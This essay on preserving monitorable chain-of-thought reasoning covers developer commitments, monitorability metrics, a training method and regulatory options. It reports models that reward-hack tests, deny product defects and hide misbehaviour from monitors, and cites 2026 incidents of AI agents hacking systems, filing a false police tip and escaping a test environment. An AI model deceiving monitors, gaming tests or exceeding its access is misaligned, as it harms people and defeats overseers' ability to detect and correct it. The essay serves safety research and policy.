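In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. They also ask developers who release a model whose new architecture has no monitorable chain of thought to explain that decision in the system card.

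The paper gives its authors' personal views and doesn't commit their employers to anything. It also warns against unconditional promises, because training that directly shapes a model's reasoning might make the model much better aligned. The authors think that could justify a small loss of monitorability.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods offer similar insight into a model. It also suggests they might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

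These norms are weaker than Aschenbrenner's proposed red line. The preference for certain architectures applies only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override its recommendations. Its example of a change to reject is an easy case, with a slight gain and a large loss. The brief doesn't say what a developer should do when the gain is large, which is the case that matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

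OpenAI has made the most specific promise. Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, states that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations its training didn't cover. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the card doesn't explain how OpenAI might define the limit. The card also doesn't specify who would judge whether the evidence was good enough. The promise has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's exception for cases of absolute necessity, because the company that wants to go ahead decides whether it may.

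OpenAI may have to make that decision soon. It concedes in the system card that if future generations of models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. Pachocki wrote three days after the release that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", again without saying what would trigger this.

Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a limit of their own.

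OpenAI has already given something up for readable reasoning. When it released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the text from pressure to look good, and that stopping rivals from copying the model was secondary. Both reasons favoured hiding the text, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices for readability. Several OpenAI researchers say the company limited the loops in Astra. That would be better evidence, but nobody outside the company knows how much it reduced performance.

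OpenAI also published detailed monitorability results for Astra, including unflattering ones, as the position paper had recommended. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI says the model uses limited recurrent depth and that this has had some effect on monitorability, but not a major one. The position paper had listed architectures that reason in hidden states as a threat to monitorability and cited research on a technique similar to OpenAI's.

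### Accidental grading

A developer can also damage readable reasoning by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect when training broke its rule against supervising chains of thought, and found violations in its earlier training. The models that graded attempts during reinforcement learning sometimes had access to the chain of thought. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

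OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm. It showed a draft of its findings to outside researchers, whose published assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news had added.

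The remaining concern is rare but important statements. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in every million, far too few to change the average grade. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, because the training run was so large that even a tiny fraction of it might exceed the training in most published research on the subject. Redwood Research puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3%.

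An earlier OpenAI experiment supports the worry that an average score can miss narrow damage. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its chain of thought, one of which was cheating on its tests. The model's overall monitorability didn't fall, though it dropped slightly on one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers suspect the penalty had little effect because the three topics rarely came up during training.

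Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the chain of thought to its graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Neither company seems to have given up readable reasoning for profit in these cases. They broke their own rules without noticing, across several models. Keeping a promise to protect reasoning therefore also requires careful engineering, and Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI. It also warns against focusing only on these mistakes. Rewards for a good final answer can affect the reasoning before it, and a model that learns from an older model's output may pick up the older model's habits.

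### The price of longer reasoning

A developer can make a model easier to monitor by having it reason at greater length. To compare models, Guan and colleagues use this score:

monitorability = share of misbehaviour the monitor catches × share of innocent behaviour it clears

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25.

The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, and ran each one at several lengths of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was much easier to monitor, but it used more computation per answer. The larger model would give slightly better answers if it could use that extra computation to reason for longer. OpenAI calls the performance lost by choosing the smaller model the "monitorability tax".

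The tax was small in these tests, but they covered only mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI trained each model only once. The measured tax also left out the time users wait for an answer. A bigger problem is that the method works only if a smaller model can match the larger one. No smaller model can match a company's best model running at full effort, so the company can't use the method for its hardest and perhaps most dangerous work.

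OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that the gap narrows as the chains get longer. In tests involving destructive actions and patients' opinions about their own illness, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as Sol's.

Developers can also ask a model about its work afterwards. Guan and colleagues asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned briefly the first time. The monitor got less information when it could see only the reply, so the new reasoning contained details that the reply left out. Follow-up questions use no extra compute until someone wants to take a closer look, but OpenAI tested only a few of them.

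Monitoring has running costs too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

### Training a model to be monitorable

The final training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose could make protection cheaper. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Training then rewards a chain for making its own output more predictable than the other chains do:

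reward = [log P(output given its own chain) − log(average P(output) over all the chains)] / number of tokens in the output

Suppose the output is a single token. The model gives it a probability of 80% after its own chain, and 10%, 20% and 10% after three others. The average of the four is 30%, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the chain contained only "let me think about this", the output would be about as likely after any of the chains, and the reward would be close to zero.

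A model could cheat by inventing a code, such as writing "apple" whenever it was about to break a rule. The method therefore penalises changes in what the model does after a given chain, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings. It also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on improving the rest.

In one test, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On hard science questions, a judge model's rating of its reasoning for completeness and clarity fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training stage recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. If the shortening had cut a chain from 1,000 tokens to 500, the repaired chain would have about 600. On AIME problems, the new stage recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the saving. Rewarding the model for writing more was competitive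 in this test, so the new method's advantage is less obvious.

It did much better when tested on two models that had learned to hide misbehaviour. One was a small coding model that cheated by passing the tests it could see without solving the problem, and the other was a customer-support model that denied product defects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
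| Coding model: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding model: honest solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Support model: defects it denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support model: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding model's chains became more than four times as long. Another version, trained only to write more, produced chains of about that length, but just 3.9% of its cheating was caught. The support model's chains stayed about the same length, so its improvement required no extra tokens.

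Much of the gain came from better behaviour. The coding model mostly switched to reasoning that led to honest solutions, although it wasn't told during training which solutions were honest. Bakker and Anwar also found that its chains of thought more often described what the program actually did. After training, the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheating.

These models are far less capable than Astra, which can do much more without writing. Bakker and Anwar say it isn't yet clear whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model trying to evade monitors. The method would also take a lot of compute on long tasks with many actions, because it has to compare each output with several alternative chains. But if something like it works on leading models, developers could keep useful chains of thought with a modest increase in tokens. That would weaken the commercial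 case for abandoning them, unless hidden reasoning proves far more efficient than experiments have found so far.

### Does readable text deserve protection?

Some people at the leading companies doubt that developers should commit to readable reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* collects an exchange that followed the story about Astra's design. In it, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that readable chains of thought were always going to be too fragile to be a long-term safeguard. He thought the effort to preserve them had been worthwhile, but he called strategies that depend on legibility "definitely doomed" and didn't want to make legibility a principle.

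Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that "things will break eventually" is no reason to break them early if they are useful in the meantime and nothing can replace them. Achiam answered that getting everyone to coordinate around such a brittle technique was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine, because it was a "fundamentally unsound basis for safety". Shavit disagreed and pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring when chains of thought can be relied on.

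Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a case similar to Shavit's. He called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said losing it would be a major tragedy. He was responding to people who thought interpretability would make readable reasoning unnecessary, or who thought the text was already useless.

The disagreement therefore centers on when a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring will be ready. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed with Achiam and predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitors. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this. He said the new monitors might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring within a year, but only if the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. He was also uneasy about relying on one AI system to decode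 the hidden activity of another.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* adds that non-specialists can read a chain of thought and understand why it is alarming. Evidence from inside a network would be harder to explain to them, and experts might trust it less.

Achiam is probably right that readable reasoning won't last as a main safeguard, and Astra's results support him. Developers therefore have reason to build a replacement, but no reason to abandon readable reasoning before the replacement works. Achiam's argument is stronger if protecting readable reasoning takes effort and attention away from finding something better. Pachocki gives some grounds for that concern by describing chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment works. But he also says the company is working on monitors that combine chains of thought with a model's internal activity, so it isn't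 relying on text alone.

### Audits, shared limits and law

If developers A and B could each promise to keep reasoning readable, and check that the other was keeping the promise, neither would have to fear being the only one to accept the drawbacks. Several researchers called for this after the Astra story. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang wanted the leading companies to commit jointly to avoiding neuralese. Carroll proposed shared limits on how far monitorability may fall. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

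One possible specification is a cap on opaque serial depth. This would rule out long chains of continuous thoughts, but it would not affect a model that needs less written reasoning because its pretraining was better.

A minimum monitorability score would account for every reason a model becomes harder to monitor, but it is harder to measure and easier to manipulate. Astra already becomes harder to monitor when asked to. A misaligned model might do the same without being asked, or might behave more openly in tests than in real use. A standard would probably need both measures.

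Someone also has to check compliance. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, compared the argument over Astra to people trying to settle questions about a company's finances by shouting on social media, without audited accounts. He wants laws that give independent experts access to companies' architectural decisions and let them report candidly to the government and the public. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* supports the idea but notes that OpenAI previously worked hard to prevent government action. It also doubts that any government body can do the job yet, so it favours voluntary commitments for now.

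Auditors would need much better access than ordinary users have. Neither the position paper nor the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing chains of thought, because public attention could push companies to make the text look harmless. Companies may show summaries instead, but these can be missing. OpenAI reported that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were absent in long simulated cyberattacks when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra. Achiam also objected that revealing how a leading model works helps others build equally capable ones. Confidential audits could avoid both the public pressure and the help to competitors, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

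O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They open with a series of incidents from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies. Parv Mahajan, who helped with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, found legible chains of thought extremely useful and warned that losing them could make outside audits much harder.

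The need for such evidence will probably grow. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect monitoring to become more important for public safety and national security as people use AI in higher-stakes settings.

Pachocki wants to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. A developer below the bar would have to stop scaling up its models, whatever its rivals were doing. A model that reasons in internal states instead of readable text could presumably still meet the bar, provided the developer could show by other means that it was safe.

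A government could instead ban a particular technique, such as feeding hidden states from one token to the next. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* considers this a last resort, for a technique that companies would otherwise race to adopt. A ban is simpler to state than a safety bar, but it could block a design that later turned out to be safe.

Either kind of rule would make Aschenbrenner's forecast less likely only if it covered every developer able to build the most capable systems. A national law would leave foreign rivals free to use the better method, and Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared rules exist. Each company would then have to give up performance without knowing whether its rivals will do the same.
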